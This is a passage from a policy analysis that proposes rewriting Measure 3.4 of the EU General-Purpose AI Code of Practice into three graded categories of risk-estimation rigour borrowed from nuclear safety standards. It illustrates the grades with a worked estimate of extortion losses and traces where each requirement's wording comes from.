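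The experts who led the drafting call the chapter a possible "starting point for global standards" in the statement that accompanies the European Commission's text. They also recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with continuous guidance from the AI Office in between. The Code dates from July 2025, so a two-year interval would put the first review in mid-2027.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, has already turned one of the Code's measures into something checkable. The report covers Commitment 8, on who at a provider is responsible for managing systemic risk. It interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and derives implementation priorities and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Somebody could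 treat Measure 3.4 the same way.

The need is probably greater there. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that current requirements leave providers considerable discretion, and that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Measure 3.4 allows this variety because it accepts anything from one adjective to a pair of numerical ranges.

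### Measure 3.4 rewritten in three grades

The table shows Measure 3.4 rewritten as a supporting requirement with three capability categories, which are the nuclear standard's grades of rigour. This version is an illustration, and no standards body has proposed it.

| Category | What the analyst must do |
|---|---|
| I | For a defined scenario and period, rate the probability and the severity of harm on scales defined in advance. Give the reasons for each rating. If the evidence fits more than one rating, choose the highest. |
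| II | For the same scenario and period, give a numerical range, with units, for the probability and the severity of harm. State the baseline, and report the added risk compared both with no model and with the best model already available. Name the source of every input. |
| III | Do everything in Category II, and calculate a full probability distribution of the harm. Vary each input and report which ones change the result most. Compare the estimate with later events every year and explain any large difference. |

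For Category I, the extortion analysts would start from the 1.3 extra successes a year that the model causes with its improved safeguards. This gives a 73% chance of at least one extra success, which they might have defined as "likely". But the success rate with an unprotected model could be from 3% to 9%, and at 9% the chance is 95%. The last sentence of Category I therefore requires them to write "very likely". They would rate severity in the same way. Unlike an ordinary verbal rating, this rule makes the least demanding analysis err on the side of caution.

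In Category II, they would report an added loss of €2.2 million to €15.4 million a year compared with no model, if the success rate is the only uncertain input. Compared with a rival model that gives criminals a 4% success rate, the range is zero to €11 million. Both ranges include the developer's tolerance of €10 million, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the added loss is within it.

Category III shows how likely the model is to exceed it. Suppose, as before, that the number of attempts, the increase in the success rate and the loss per success are each within a factor of two of the best guess with 90% confidence, and that the errors are independent. Adding the sampling error from the 200 safeguard tests gives a 90% range of about €2 million to €22 million, with a 29% chance that the true average is above €10 million. The safeguard tests contribute only about 3% of the variance on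 a logarithmic scale, so running more of them would hardly narrow the range. The developer would do better to spend the money on evidence about the other three inputs.

The yearly comparison is less conclusive. The analysts expect about 5.3 successful attempts a year, including four that would happen without the model. If the police count ten, the estimate could still be right, because chance alone would produce ten or more in about 4% of years, but the analysts would have good reason to recheck the inputs. For a biological attack, nobody should wait for the final harm to make the comparison, so the analysts would have to check earlier steps, such as how many people try to get dangerous help from the model.

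### Borrowed and new wording

Most of the concepts in the three categories already appear somewhere, and all four sources supply at least one.

| Wording in the redraft | Origin | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and severity of harm | The Code, Measure 3.4 | Nothing |
| For a defined scenario | SaferAI's criterion on publishing a probability and severity for each scenario | "Defined" |
| And period | ISO's time-related factors | The duty to state it |
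| Scales defined in advance | ISO/IEC 23894, on deciding how to measure likelihood and consequences | "In advance" |
| Choose the highest rating | NRC staff's acceptance of shortcuts that overstate risk | The rule itself |
| A numerical range with units | An optional example in Measure 3.4 | The duty to use it |
| The baseline | The Profile's footnote on harm | The duty to report two baselines |
| The source of every input | The NRC's guidance on documentation | Its use for AI |
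| A probability distribution | An optional format in Measure 3.4 | The duty to use it |
| Vary each input | Jackson and colleagues' advice on sensitivity analysis | The duty to do it |
| Compare with later events | The Code, Measure 4.1, which mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" | The yearly check |
| Three categories | The 2009 edition of the ASME/ANS standard | Their use for AI |

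The redraft mainly turns options into requirements. For example, the Code offers a probability distribution as one of several formats, while Category III requires it. The redraft also omits two phrases from Measure 3.4, "other adequate formats" and "at least state-of-the-art".

The requirements still need a rule for which category a provider must use. The NRC's approach of basing the category on the decision would work well here. Category I could be enough when even the highest plausible rating is far below the limit. A provider that relies on safeguards to get below the limit would need Category II, and one whose range includes the limit would need Category III. Without such a rule, most providers would presumably choose Category I, which takes an afternoon, over a full model that may need weeks of experts' time.

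Leaving out "state-of-the-art" also has a drawback, because a requirement with that phrase becomes stricter as methods improve, while a fixed requirement has to be revised. AI methods change much faster than reactor analysis, so a fixed text would date quickly. But until experts agree on what the state of the art is, the phrase gives a reviewer little to enforce. A fixed text, reviewed every two years as the Code's drafters recommended for the whole chapter, would at least let the provider and the reviewer know beforehand what counts as enough.
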